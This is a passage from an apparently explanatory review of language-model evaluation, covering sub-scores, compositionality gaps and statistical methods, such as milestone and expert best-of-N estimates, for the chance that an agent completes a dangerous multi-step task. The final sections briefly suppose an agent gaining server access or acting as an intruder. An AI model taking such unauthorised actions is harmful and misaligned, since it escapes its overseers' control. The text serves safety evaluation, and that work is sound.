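They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and quantitative reasoning, and had o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten volunteers who saw samples of the questions chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time. For each ability, the team estimated how much each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) affects its errors on those questions. They then set the most important 1.024% of the parameters in the model's feed-forward layers to zero.

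The Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that it loses:

score = (original accuracy − damaged accuracy)/(original accuracy − chance accuracy).

If a model scores 65% on a test with four options and 55% after the damage, its score is (65 − 55)/(65 − 25) = 0.25. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a mathematics, a logic and a coding benchmark:

| Damaged ability | GSM8K | LogiQA | HumanEval |
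|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.266 |
| Semantic relationships | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.328 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.227 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.243 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks draw on mixtures of abilities that their labels don't reveal. GSM8K, for example, seems to depend more on stored knowledge than on quantitative reasoning.

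Unlike correlations, an intervention like this can show that certain parameters contribute to a model's success, but not that they support only the named ability. The parameters that matter most for answering arithmetic questions may also matter for reading any question. Kim and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen parameters, or with parameters that are important for ordinary text. They also don't report whether the damage to quantitative reasoning hurt the quantitative questions more than the other nine sets. Qu and Gomes's experiment with attention heads was more convincing because switching off the same number of random heads had little effect.

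The scores also need checking. In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues report that Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.3% to 74.2% after the damage to quantitative reasoning. That gives a score of 0.040, but in their main results they report 0.060 for the same model, benchmark and damage. The difference is large, given that all ten GSM8K scores in the main results lie between 0.044 and 0.091.

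They interpret the negative scores as evidence that irrelevant abilities can interfere with answering, and say that removing those abilities raises accuracy on LogiQA by one or two percentage points. But LogiQA has four options, so a score of −0.010 can't correspond to a gain of more than about 0.75 points, and a change that small is weak evidence of interference.

Finally, the results describe how particular models solve a benchmark, and another model might solve it differently. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Qwen and a Mistral model and found an average similarity of 0.64 between the models' profiles, on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call broadly consistent. But by their formula, two profiles of ten random numbers would typically have a similarity of about 0.75, so 0.64 isn't good evidence of agreement.

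### Whether one score would do

The main objection to sub-scores is that models good at one skill tend to be good at the others. If so, a model's total score already gives a good estimate of each skill.

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden scores, called factors, that could explain the correlations between observed scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure is 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

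Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. A single overall ability score for each model predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.90. Adding a separate ability score for each benchmark raised the AUC to 0.95, but most of the predictive power came from the overall score.

They also assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted their models. Some of the more flexible models still fitted well, even though the groupings were now meaningless. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a set of skill labels is right.

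One factor isn't always enough to explain how models' scores vary. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds that one factor explains only 47% of the variation, while the best solution has three. One of the three reflects how readily a model refuses requests, and another, which includes truthfulness, is almost unrelated to it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis of 29 models on ordinary benchmarks, which found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at only 0.43 and 0.51.

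How strongly skills correlate also depends on which models are included. In a group of people aged five to forty, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated, but among forty-year-olds they are hardly related. Collections of language models often mix tiny and very large ones, and Hardy and colleagues found that overall ability rises strongly with size. Their separate instruction-following factor hardly depended on size and was closely linked to how developers had tuned the model. Someone choosing between models of similar size may therefore learn more from sub-scores than the overall correlations suggest.

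Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) give the best direct comparison of single-ability and several-ability methods in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They tested 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. For each new model, they used its answers on some tasks to predict its accuracy on others. Both methods used other models' results on the target questions, so neither had the disadvantage that the single-ability method had in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

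An overall ability combined with three further ones predicted accuracy on unfamiliar tasks better than a single ability did. The improvement was much smaller on new questions from familiar tasks. After 16 well-chosen questions, predictions of accuracy on 112 unfamiliar tasks were off by less than seven percentage points on average. But the three further abilities came from fitting the data and don't correspond to named skills such as arithmetic or planning, so the result supports measuring more than one ability but not any particular list of sub-skills.

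### When a sub-score is worth reporting

In 2008, the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed that a sub-score is worth reporting only if it predicts the test-taker's true sub-score better than the total score does. A true arithmetic score, for example, is the score someone would get if they could answer endless arithmetic questions. In practice, it has to be estimated from their score on a short arithmetic section or on the whole test. Because the section has few questions, the total can be the better predictor even though it also measures other skills.

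The sub-score's reliability, r, is the share of its variation that comes from real differences rather than chance. Let R be the reliability of the total, and let ρ be the correlation between the true sub-score and the true total. The sub-score has added value if

r > ρ²R.

The left side is the share of variation in true sub-scores that the observed sub-score can predict, and the right side is the share that the observed total can predict.

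Suppose a ten-question arithmetic section has a reliability of 0.60, the whole test has a reliability of 0.90, and ρ is 0.9. The right side is 0.81 × 0.90 = 0.73, which is above 0.60, so the total score predicts arithmetic skill better than the arithmetic score does. If the section had 40 similar questions, its reliability would be about 0.86. The right side cannot exceed 0.81, so the arithmetic score would be worth reporting even though it is still highly correlated with the total.

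Sub-scores on human exams often fail this test because people can't answer hundreds of questions on every skill. Language models can, so a strong correlation between skills is less of an obstacle for them. The test is still hard to pass for an ability that appears in only a few questions, as many of those Zhang and colleagues study do.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the median correlation between estimates of the same ability from two benchmarks was 0.66, which we can treat as a rough estimate of reliability. If the total score had a reliability of 0.95, a typical ability would be worth reporting only if its true correlation with the total were below about 0.83. They don't report that correlation, so we can't tell how many of the 35 abilities meet this condition.

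### Models with unusual profiles

Haberman's criterion, like factor analysis, describes a group of test-takers as a whole, so a total score can predict a skill well for most models but badly for a few. Those few may be the ones someone wants to use.

In Ye and colleagues' results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 17th overall. It ranked 18th of 23 for subject knowledge, 6th for the quality of its written solutions, and first at recognising what kind of thinking a question was meant to test, such as remembering or analysing. Its overall rank would mislead a teacher who wanted help sorting exam questions. OpenAI's o1-mini ranked 19th overall, but third in mathematics and 20th in politics.

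Ranks can exaggerate such differences. On a six-level scale of kinds of thinking, Claude's answers were off by an average of 0.81 levels, and the fifth-ranked model's by 0.91. Searching 23 models for odd combinations will also turn up some that are due to chance, so an unusual profile needs to be confirmed on new questions.

In Srivatsa and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B-Math was better than GPT-4o at solving problems but worse at locating errors, an unusual profile that narrow training on mathematics may explain. Ranking the two models by problems solved would put them in the wrong order for anyone who needed a model to find errors.

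## Whether scores on the parts predict success on the whole

If a model sets up 90% of problems correctly and gets 90% of the arithmetic right, multiplying the two scores gives an estimated success rate of 81% on whole problems. The assumptions behind this estimate are often false, and the actual rate can be higher or lower.

### The conjunctive model and its bounds

The calculation uses the conjunctive model, in which every required sub-skill must succeed. Let pᵢ be the share of problems on which skill i succeeds, and let W be the share of problems solved whole. If success at one skill is unrelated to success at the others, then

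W = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Four skills at 90% each give 0.9⁴, or 65.6%.

Skills are rarely unrelated, because a long or confusing problem tends to be hard in several ways at once. Without independence, the four scores give only a range. Out of 100 problems, each skill fails on ten. At best, all four skills fail on the same ten problems, and the model solves the other 90. At worst, they fail on forty different problems, and it solves 60. In general,

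1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ W ≤ the smallest pᵢ,

with zero as the lower bound if the left side is negative. The upper bound holds because a model can't solve a problem on which a required skill fails, so its weakest skill limits the total. The lower bound holds because every unsolved problem involves at least one failed skill, so there can't be more unsolved problems than separate failures. The range widens quickly as skills are added. Ten skills at 90% allow anything from 0% to 90%, and independence gives 35%.

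The upper bound assumes only that each skill is necessary, and the lower bound assumes only that the skills together are sufficient. If a model's score on whole problems is above the upper bound, at least one of the tests requires something that the whole problem doesn't. If the score is below the lower bound, the whole problem requires something that none of the tests covers. Published results include violations of both bounds.

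### Models that do better on the whole than on the parts

We can check the upper bound with the scores that Hou and colleagues published for SMART. Solving a word problem should require both reasoning and arithmetic, so a model's final-answer accuracy shouldn't exceed the lower of those two scores. It does for all 22 models. These are six of them, with scores in percent:

| Model | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Upper bound | Final answer |
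|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.05 | 62.15 | 9.05 | 45.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 28.96 | 49.55 | 28.96 | 77.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.26 | 94.72 | 49.26 | 88.95 |
| GPT-4o | 64.45 | 45.64 | 45.64 | 57.65 |
| Phi-4 | 64.12 | 96.45 | 64.12 | 89.55 |
| GPT-5 | 93.40 | 98.52 | 93.40 | 94.45 |

GPT-5's excess of about one point could be due to chance or a few false positives. Those can't explain Llama 3.1 8B's excess, because on at least 36% of the problems it solved the whole problem but failed the reasoning test. It may have remembered some of those answers, but the main cause is probably the formal language that the reasoning test requires. Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Large scored higher on whole problems than on either test, so for them both tests must have required something that solving the whole problem didn't.

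The reasoning score is also a poor predictor of which model will solve more of the original problems. Phi-4 and GPT-4o have almost the same reasoning score, but Phi-4's accuracy on the original problems is 32 points higher.

Something similar happened when An and colleagues tested the steps of GSM8K problems one at a time, as a baseline for their method of supplying earlier results. Their six small models scored between 11% and 29% on steps that involve extracting quantitative data from text, but solved between 78% and 94% of the whole problems. The upper bound doesn't strictly apply, because not every problem has a step with that label, but a model can't solve a word problem without extracting the numbers from it.

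A rough calculation from the reported averages also shows that skill scores predicted success on whole problems poorly for these two models. Qwen 3B averaged 74% across the separate GSM8K skills, and a problem has about 3.9 steps, so it would solve about 31% of problems if its success at each step were independent. It solved 80%. Granite 2B averaged only 62%, which predicts about 15%, but it solved 83%, slightly more than Qwen 3B.

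An and colleagues don't explain the low extraction scores, and they describe Qwen 3B as extracting data reliably although it scored 25%. The scores may be low because a step is ambiguous outside its problem, or because the model that judged the answers required a particular form of reply. An and colleagues argue that tests of isolated skills overestimate what a model can do in a real task, but in their own GSM8K results the tests appear to underestimate it.

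A whole question can also be easier than its parts because it contains more clues. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models did better on questions combining several geographical conditions than on questions about the separate conditions. If the extra conditions rule out some possible answers, a model can find the right one without being sure about each condition.

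### The compositionality gap

In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues described the opposite problem, where a model answers every part of a question correctly but gets the whole question wrong. They studied questions that chain two facts, such as "What is the capital of the second largest country in Africa by area?" A model might correctly identify the country as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and give its capital as Kinshasa when asked separately, yet still answer the combined question incorrectly.

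The compositionality gap is the share of problems whose parts a model solves separately, minus the share it solves whole. It is also the difference between two kinds of surprise:

gap = (parts all right, whole wrong) − (whole right, some part wrong).

The gap can therefore be zero even when many predictions are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out. Some researchers report only the first term, the rate at which a model answers the sub-questions correctly but gets the whole question wrong. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that this rate was as high as 18% for two-step questions. It also found cases where a model answered the whole question correctly without answering its sub-questions correctly.

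#### A choice followed by a sum

The largest comparison of parts and wholes comes from *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Its 260 questions, all written by hand, each combine a common-sense step with a single arithmetic operation. In one question, you have a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and you must put all the electrical items in a weatherproof cabinet. How many items go in? The answer is five.

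Two sub-questions test the steps separately. One leaves out the numbers and asks which items go in the cabinet. The other names the drill, the cords and the leaf blower as the items to store, and asks how many there are. The models saw two worked examples and wrote out their reasoning on every question.

Across 61 models with downloadable weights, the median accuracy was above 85% on each step. The models solved both steps separately in nearly 75% of cases, but their median accuracy on whole questions was 42%. Every model had a gap, from 12.8 to 41.1 percentage points. The table shows five of the models, along with people who had no special training.

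| Solver | Common sense | Arithmetic | Both steps | Whole question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 89.4 | 86.1 | 77.2 | 36.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.6 | 95.0 | 91.7 | 56.7 | 35.0 |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 66.7 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
| People | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 | −3.9 |

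For all five models, multiplying the two step scores gives the "both steps" figure to within a point. So independence was a good assumption here, and the conjunctive model failed because having both skills wasn't enough to answer the whole question. The shortfall also varied between models. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B did about equally well on the steps but scored 17 points apart on whole questions.

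People did slightly worse than Llama 3.3 70B on the commonsense and arithmetic steps when each was asked separately, but better on whole questions. No one answered both a whole question and its sub-questions, so the 78.9% combines different people's answers, and the human figures show the gap for a group rather than for any one person. The 3.9-point difference is seven questions out of 180 and could be chance, but a gap as large as the models' would have been obvious.

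Alazraki and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of eight commercial models from OpenAI and Google, which scored between 28% and 72% on whole questions. They didn't report how often these models solved both steps, but the scores on each step limit the possible range. One model scored 94% and 98% on the steps, so it must have solved both at least 92% of the time. It scored 67% on whole questions, a gap of at least 25 points. Another scored 72% and 76% on the steps, so it solved both at most 72% of the time. It scored 68% on whole questions, so its gap was at most four points. The OpenAI results come from only 60 questions, and all eight models are old, so we can't infer from these figures how large the gap is for the best models now.

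#### What goes wrong in the combined question

In one question, a virtual fitness coach awards a medal for each sports event with at least 20 active athletes. The user has jogged alone every day for a week, played two soccer matches, played basketball four times and run the London marathon. The correct answer is three medals. When asked only which events qualify, Llama 3.3 70B correctly left out basketball, which has ten players on court. When it also had to count the medals, it included all four basketball games, citing "multiple matches per session", and answered seven.

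The whole question is also longer than the commonsense sub-question and contains numbers that don't matter for the choice. To test the effect of these numbers, Alazraki and colleagues added them to the commonsense sub-questions. They conclude that the extra context isn't the main cause of the gap. That holds for large models, but less clearly for small ones. Llama 3.3 70B's commonsense score fell by only about two points, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 81.1% to 62.8%. Multiplying the 8B model's lower score by its arithmetic score gives a predicted 53% on whole questions. The extra numbers could therefore account for nearly half of the gap between the 68.3% it solved in parts and the 33.3% it solved whole.

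The sub-questions may also leave out a skill that the whole question requires. The commonsense sub-question explicitly asks which items belong in the cabinet, while the whole question requires the model to recognize that it has to choose. However, the worked examples demonstrated a choice followed by a calculation. Prompting the models to pose and answer their own sub-questions, a technique from Press and colleagues, also reduced the average gap for 16 models only from 29 to 27 points.

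The order of the steps doesn't seem to explain the gap either. On 30 questions that put the arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.7% and 70.0% on the steps and 36.7% on the whole. Given those two step scores, it must have got both steps right on at least 46.7% of the questions, so there was still a gap of at least ten points, although the arithmetic in these questions was harder.

#### Questions where the gap is small

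On two older benchmarks, scores on the parts predicted success on the whole well. MultiArith has two-step arithmetic problems. In one, Kaleb buys six tickets at $9 each and has three left after a ride, and the model must work out that he spent $27 on the ride. The same 16 models solved both steps almost every time, and the average gap between that rate and their success rate on whole problems was below one percentage point. Scores this near 100% left little room for a gap, though QVQ 72B solved both steps in 96.7% of the problems but the whole problem in only 87.8%.

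Bamboogle, a set of two-fact questions by Press and colleagues, is a better test because it was harder for the models. On average, they answered both parts correctly for 53% of the questions and the whole question correctly for 52%. In more than 80% of the cases where they got the whole question wrong, they also got at least one part wrong when it was asked separately.

The part scores predicted the total score on whole questions well, but could have been wrong about nearly one question in five. Models failed 48% of the whole questions, and in up to a fifth of those failures, or nearly 10% of all questions, they had answered both parts correctly. The share of questions with both parts right differs from the share of whole questions right by only about one point, so models must have answered almost as many whole questions correctly without getting both parts right.

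### Shaky parts and missing parts

A gap between scores on the parts and success on the whole might appear because the model never reliably knew the parts. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, point out that one correct answer to a sub-question doesn't establish that a model reliably knows the fact. They asked about dates and historical order, for example whether the telephone or flight came first. They counted a question only if the model gave the right answer for each fact consistently across several wordings and also answered each sub-question correctly.

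This stricter rule excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that would have passed on the sub-questions alone. It lowered the failure rate on whole questions by only 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model, so unreliable knowledge explains some, but not most, of the gap.

Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled separate facts at similar rates, between 87.7% and 89.9%. On two-fact questions that passed the rule, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. The two Qwen models could easily be equally good at combining facts they knew, but DeepHermes-3 was clearly worse. On six-fact questions, every model with enough data failed at least two thirds of the time.

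The problem remained when the prompt supplied the facts. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented people, places and quantities, and it answered all the sub-questions correctly for 36 of 165 questions. They report that it failed 88.9% of those 36 whole questions, but the results for the separate question types add up to 28 failures, or 78%.

The list of parts may also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues ran their roadmap test on six models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, using 354 problems. On 33% to 48% of the problems, the models could reach each intermediate goal separately but failed the whole problem at every level of help. The range was 24% to 37% after the team removed failures that a language model attributed to faulty grading.

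These rates don't apply to mathematics problems in general, because the team chose problems that an 8-billion-parameter model failed as a whole while reaching the separate goals. The team counted a goal as reached if the model got it right at least once in eight attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would meet that standard 94% of the time.

The models still failed after receiving the correct intermediate results, so unreliable intermediate steps can't explain those failures. But the models still had to do the last step themselves, and the team never tested that step separately because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. A model that can't do the last step will appear to have a compositionality gap, even if it only lacks the skill for that step.

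### Skills learned separately

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to know exactly which skills a model has or how it learned them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) avoids this problem by teaching models new skills one at a time. Each skill is a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned inputs that replaces a written instruction and leaves the model unchanged.

Some of the skills rearrange or change digits. One shifts a number's digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps the two digits in each neighbouring pair, turning that result into 66747328. Others edit the name or the total in a record. The researchers told the model which two skills to use and in what order, so it didn't have to plan.

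They compared two ways of applying a pair of skills. In the first, the model received both blocks in one call and had to give the final result directly. In the second, it applied the first skill and wrote out the result in one call, then applied the second skill to that result in another. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Task | Model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4 | 100.0 |
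| Digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3 | 99.9 |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 88.2 |
| Digits | Gemma-3-1B | 2.7 | 100.0 |
| Records | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6 | 100.0 |
| Records | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| Records | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 99.0 |

The 88.2% includes a training run in which the language model failed to learn one skill. Without that run, the figure is 98.1%. Accuracy was high on nearly all the skills alone, so the conjunctive model predicts close to 100% for most pairs. That prediction was right with two calls but far too high with one. Two calls also give the language model more computation, so writing down the intermediate result may not explain all of the improvement.

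Soft prompts are a special case, so these numbers don't measure how often models fail in general. An ordinary model learns to add and multiply from text in which the two often occur together, but each of these blocks was trained without another new block beside it. Most of the digit skills also depended heavily on the block's position. When the researchers left 20 empty positions between a block and its input, the skill's effect almost disappeared for 63 of 66 skills. Written instructions normally still work across a gap. The one-call condition also left the model no room to reason in writing.

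Accuracy was much higher for familiar combinations. During training, the digit blocks had appeared beside operations that the model already knew. When a single call combined the blocks with those operations, median accuracy was 100% in either order.

Blocks with the same standalone score can behave very differently in combination, because a block may work well only with the partners it was trained beside. When the researchers retrained blocks beside particular partners, median accuracy on those pairs rose to 98.0% for one Qwen model and 95.3% for another. They then replaced the partners with separately trained blocks for the same operations. Accuracy on the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though every replacement scored at least 90% alone.

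Skills were easier to combine as written procedures with worked examples than as soft prompts, at least in the largest model. In each of 18 pairs, one skill edited the name and the other edited the total. With the written procedures, Qwen2.5-7B came within ten points of its two-call accuracy on 16 of the pairs, while with soft prompts the skills interfered with each other on all 18.

### Conditions for a good prediction

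The first condition for scores on a part to predict success on the whole is that both use the same format. SMART's arithmetic test supports this indirectly. Its prompt probably discouraged models from writing out steps. The 14 models that did well on the test all solved at least 88% of the original problems, and the other eight all solved less than 78%. If the prompt for the original problems also discouraged written steps, it would have lowered the same models' scores on both.

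A change in answer format can also make a model seem better at combining skills. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested models that answer questions about audio recordings. With a new prompt, MiniCPM-o's score on combined mathematics questions rose by 41.67 points when a program looked for the answer between two tags. The score hardly changed when a language model read the replies instead, so the prompt had mostly taught MiniCPM-o where to put its answer.

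Context can affect accuracy even when the format and the facts are the same. *GSM-Agent* (2025) hides the facts of GSM8K problems in a collection of documents, so the model sees only the question and has to search for the rest. GPT-5's accuracy was roughly 33 points lower in this setting than when its prompt included all the necessary documents. Its accuracy with the facts supplied was therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy when it had to search for them.

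Checking whether a combination of steps is familiar to a model is harder, because developers rarely publish their training data. Alazraki and colleagues estimated familiarity indirectly, from how predictable a text is to the model. By this measure, the whole questions looked less like the models' training data than the separate steps did. This fits the small gaps on MultiArith, whose two-step sums resemble many school exercises, but it's only a correlation.

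The last condition is that the model writes down its intermediate results. When Yu and colleagues let models write a chain of thought, failures on questions whose facts the models knew became three to five times less common. In the audio study, a prompt that laid out the steps helped all four models with factual questions, by 1.90 to 14.63 points, but with mathematics it helped two and hurt two. Writing down an intermediate judgement, such as "basketball counts", doesn't help if the judgement is wrong. In *AgentCoMa*, the models wrote out their steps throughout and still had large gaps between their scores on the parts and on the whole.

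When any of these conditions is in doubt, testing some whole problems is usually better than measuring the parts more precisely. Even if four skills are each measured perfectly at 90%, the success rate on whole problems could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and that range is valid only if the four skills are both necessary and sufficient. A random sample of 100 whole problems gives the success rate to within about ten points, without assuming anything about skills. Sampling requires many more attempts only when success is so rare that 100 attempts may not include any.

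## Estimating rare success from the stages of a task

Safety evaluators want to know how likely an AI agent is to complete a dangerous task with many steps, such as setting up its own servers. Even a small probability may be too high, but evaluators often have no whole-task successes to count. If the success rate is 1 in 10,000, seeing one success would take about 10,000 runs on average, and each run can take hours. A hundred failures in a row would show only that the success rate is probably below about 3%. Evaluators therefore try to estimate the probability from the stages of the task.

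### Multiplying the success rates of the stages

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). It has four steps:

1. List the milestones that a run must pass, in order.
2. For each milestone, prepare a starting state in which the earlier ones are already complete.
3. Run the agent several times from each starting state, and record how often it passes the next milestone.
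4. Multiply the success rates.

For k milestones, the estimate is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

Each pᵢ is the chance of passing milestone i after passing all the earlier ones, so the milestones don't have to be independent, even though the product has the same form as the conjunctive model with independent skills. The product is exact if every successful run passes the milestones in order and the prepared states are like the ones the agent would reach by itself.

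Suppose a task has three milestones, and the agent passes each one 10% of the time. It completes the task once in 1,000 runs on average, so 100 complete runs would probably include no successes. With 100 runs at each milestone, evaluators would see about ten successes per milestone, and their estimate of the overall success rate would usually be within a factor of two of the true value.

The method can also give an upper limit on the success rate when the agent never succeeds. On the four-milestone task "Implement paper", two of Google's early Gemini models each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues started by assuming that every success rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely. After ten failures, the average estimate for a milestone is 1/12, and the product of four such averages is about one in 20,700. They reported the upper end of a 97.5% interval, which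 was below one in 2,700.

That starting assumption affects the result. Before any runs, it gives each milestone an average success rate of one half, so merely dividing a task into ten milestones would put the average estimate for the whole task at one in 1,024.

### Comparing the estimates with measured success

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the accuracy of such estimates in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, using tasks that agents complete often enough for successes to be counted. They gave ten short tasks to agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o. In one, the agent had to calculate how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the distance to the Moon. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times per milestone. They took the starting states for the milestone runs from random runs that had passed the previous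 milestone, instead of writing them by hand.

They graded the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading required the right value at every milestone, in order, while the other method counted only the final answer. All figures except the number of milestones are percentages.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Every milestone right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
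| Agent script | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 |
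| Double then double | 8 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 |

Under strict grading, the estimates were good, and only one measured rate was above its upper limit. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten measured rates were above their limits. Two of these, marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, were above by less than two points, which could be chance. The gaps for the scavenger hunt and freon volume are far too large to be chance.

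The reason is that an agent can succeed in two ways:

P(success) = P(success through every milestone) + P(success by another route).

The milestone method estimates only the first term. In the freon task, 58 runs got every milestone right, and another 33 reached the right final answer without doing so. Some agents took a route the task's designers hadn't expected, such as calculating in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour. Others guessed an intermediate result, or solved a milestone but didn't submit the value. The order of the milestones can also be arbitrary, since a programmer fixing several bugs in a large program, for example, can often start with any of them.

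A lucky guess is a false positive in a mathematics test but a real success in a safety test, because an agent that guesses its way into a server still gains access. A method that leaves out unexpected routes will therefore make the agent look safer than it is. Such a method suits tasks with only one practical route, such as downloading wallet software, creating a Bitcoin wallet and generating an address.

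Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 25%, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare success. The exception is the agent script task, where the estimate was 0.1% but the measured rate was 3%, or 1% under the strict grading. Only seven of the 100 runs had passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and the runs that continued from them mostly failed. When the team instead started the later runs from a solution written by a person, the estimate rose about fortyfold, to 4.3%.

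#### Help from an expert

Phuong and colleagues used another method, called expert best-of-N, for milestones the agent never passes. At each step, the model writes N possible continuations and a program sorts them from most to least probable. An expert goes down the list and chooses the first one that seems to make progress. Choosing the i-th continuation counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

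The estimate halves at each step even if the first continuation is right. In the task "double then double", the agent repeatedly doubles a number. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, which is what eight first choices in a row would give, (1/2)⁸. Højmark and colleagues found that the method's estimates were too low on all ten tasks and hardly related to the measured rates. Adding trivial steps to an easy task can give it the same estimate as a hard one, so no formula could convert the estimates into reliable probabilities.

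### What a failed attempt costs the agent

An estimate of an agent's chance of success in one run isn't enough to tell how likely it is to succeed if it can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated the chance of completing a task within B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. This chance depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

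If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all k milestones in a row. With B attempts, such a streak could start in roughly B places, and each streak succeeds with probability pᵏ if every milestone has the same success rate p, so the chance of completing the task is about Bpᵏ. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to place them, so the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!. Both formulas apply only when success is rare.

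Suppose there are four milestones, each with a success rate of one in 1,000, and the agent makes 100 attempts.

| What a failure erases | Formula | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | Bp⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Progress since the start or the halfway point | (Bp²)²/2 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Nothing but the attempt | (Bp)⁴/24 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Keeping all progress makes success about 40,000 times as likely, even though the milestone success rates are the same. In real tasks, a failure may or may not erase earlier progress. An agent that fails to open a second account may still have the first, but an intruder that sets off an alarm may lose all its access.

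Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to the 40 failures in "Implement paper". They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The worst case in the calculation is close to an 8.8% success rate at every milestone, because a model with that rate would still fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time.

If failures erase all progress, the record supports the 1% limit for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. The record supports the limit for only ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, because at 8.8% per milestone, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and more than 1% in eleven.

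Testing quickly becomes impractical as the number of attempts grows. To show that an agent with a million attempts has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed test runs if each failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if failures erase none.

#### Prepared states and real ones

These limits depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which the tests don't check. Under this assumption, the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is no higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The assumption fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts, or if the states it reaches by itself are easier to continue from. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip milestones or take another route. The estimates in the 2024 experiment were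 too low because that assumption failed.

The assumption can also fail when success at different milestones has a shared cause. Suppose a task has two milestones, and 1% of networks have a weak password that lets the agent pass both. It fails both on all other networks. If evaluators test each milestone on freshly chosen networks, they will measure a 1% success rate at each and multiply the rates to get 0.01%. But an agent that passes the first milestone must be on a network with the weak password, so it will also pass the second. Its true chance of completing the task is 1%.

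Evaluators would see this if they started the second test from the agent's own successful runs, as Højmark's team did. But an agent that has never passed the first milestone has no such runs, so evaluators have to prepare a starting state themselves.

### Other ways to estimate rare events

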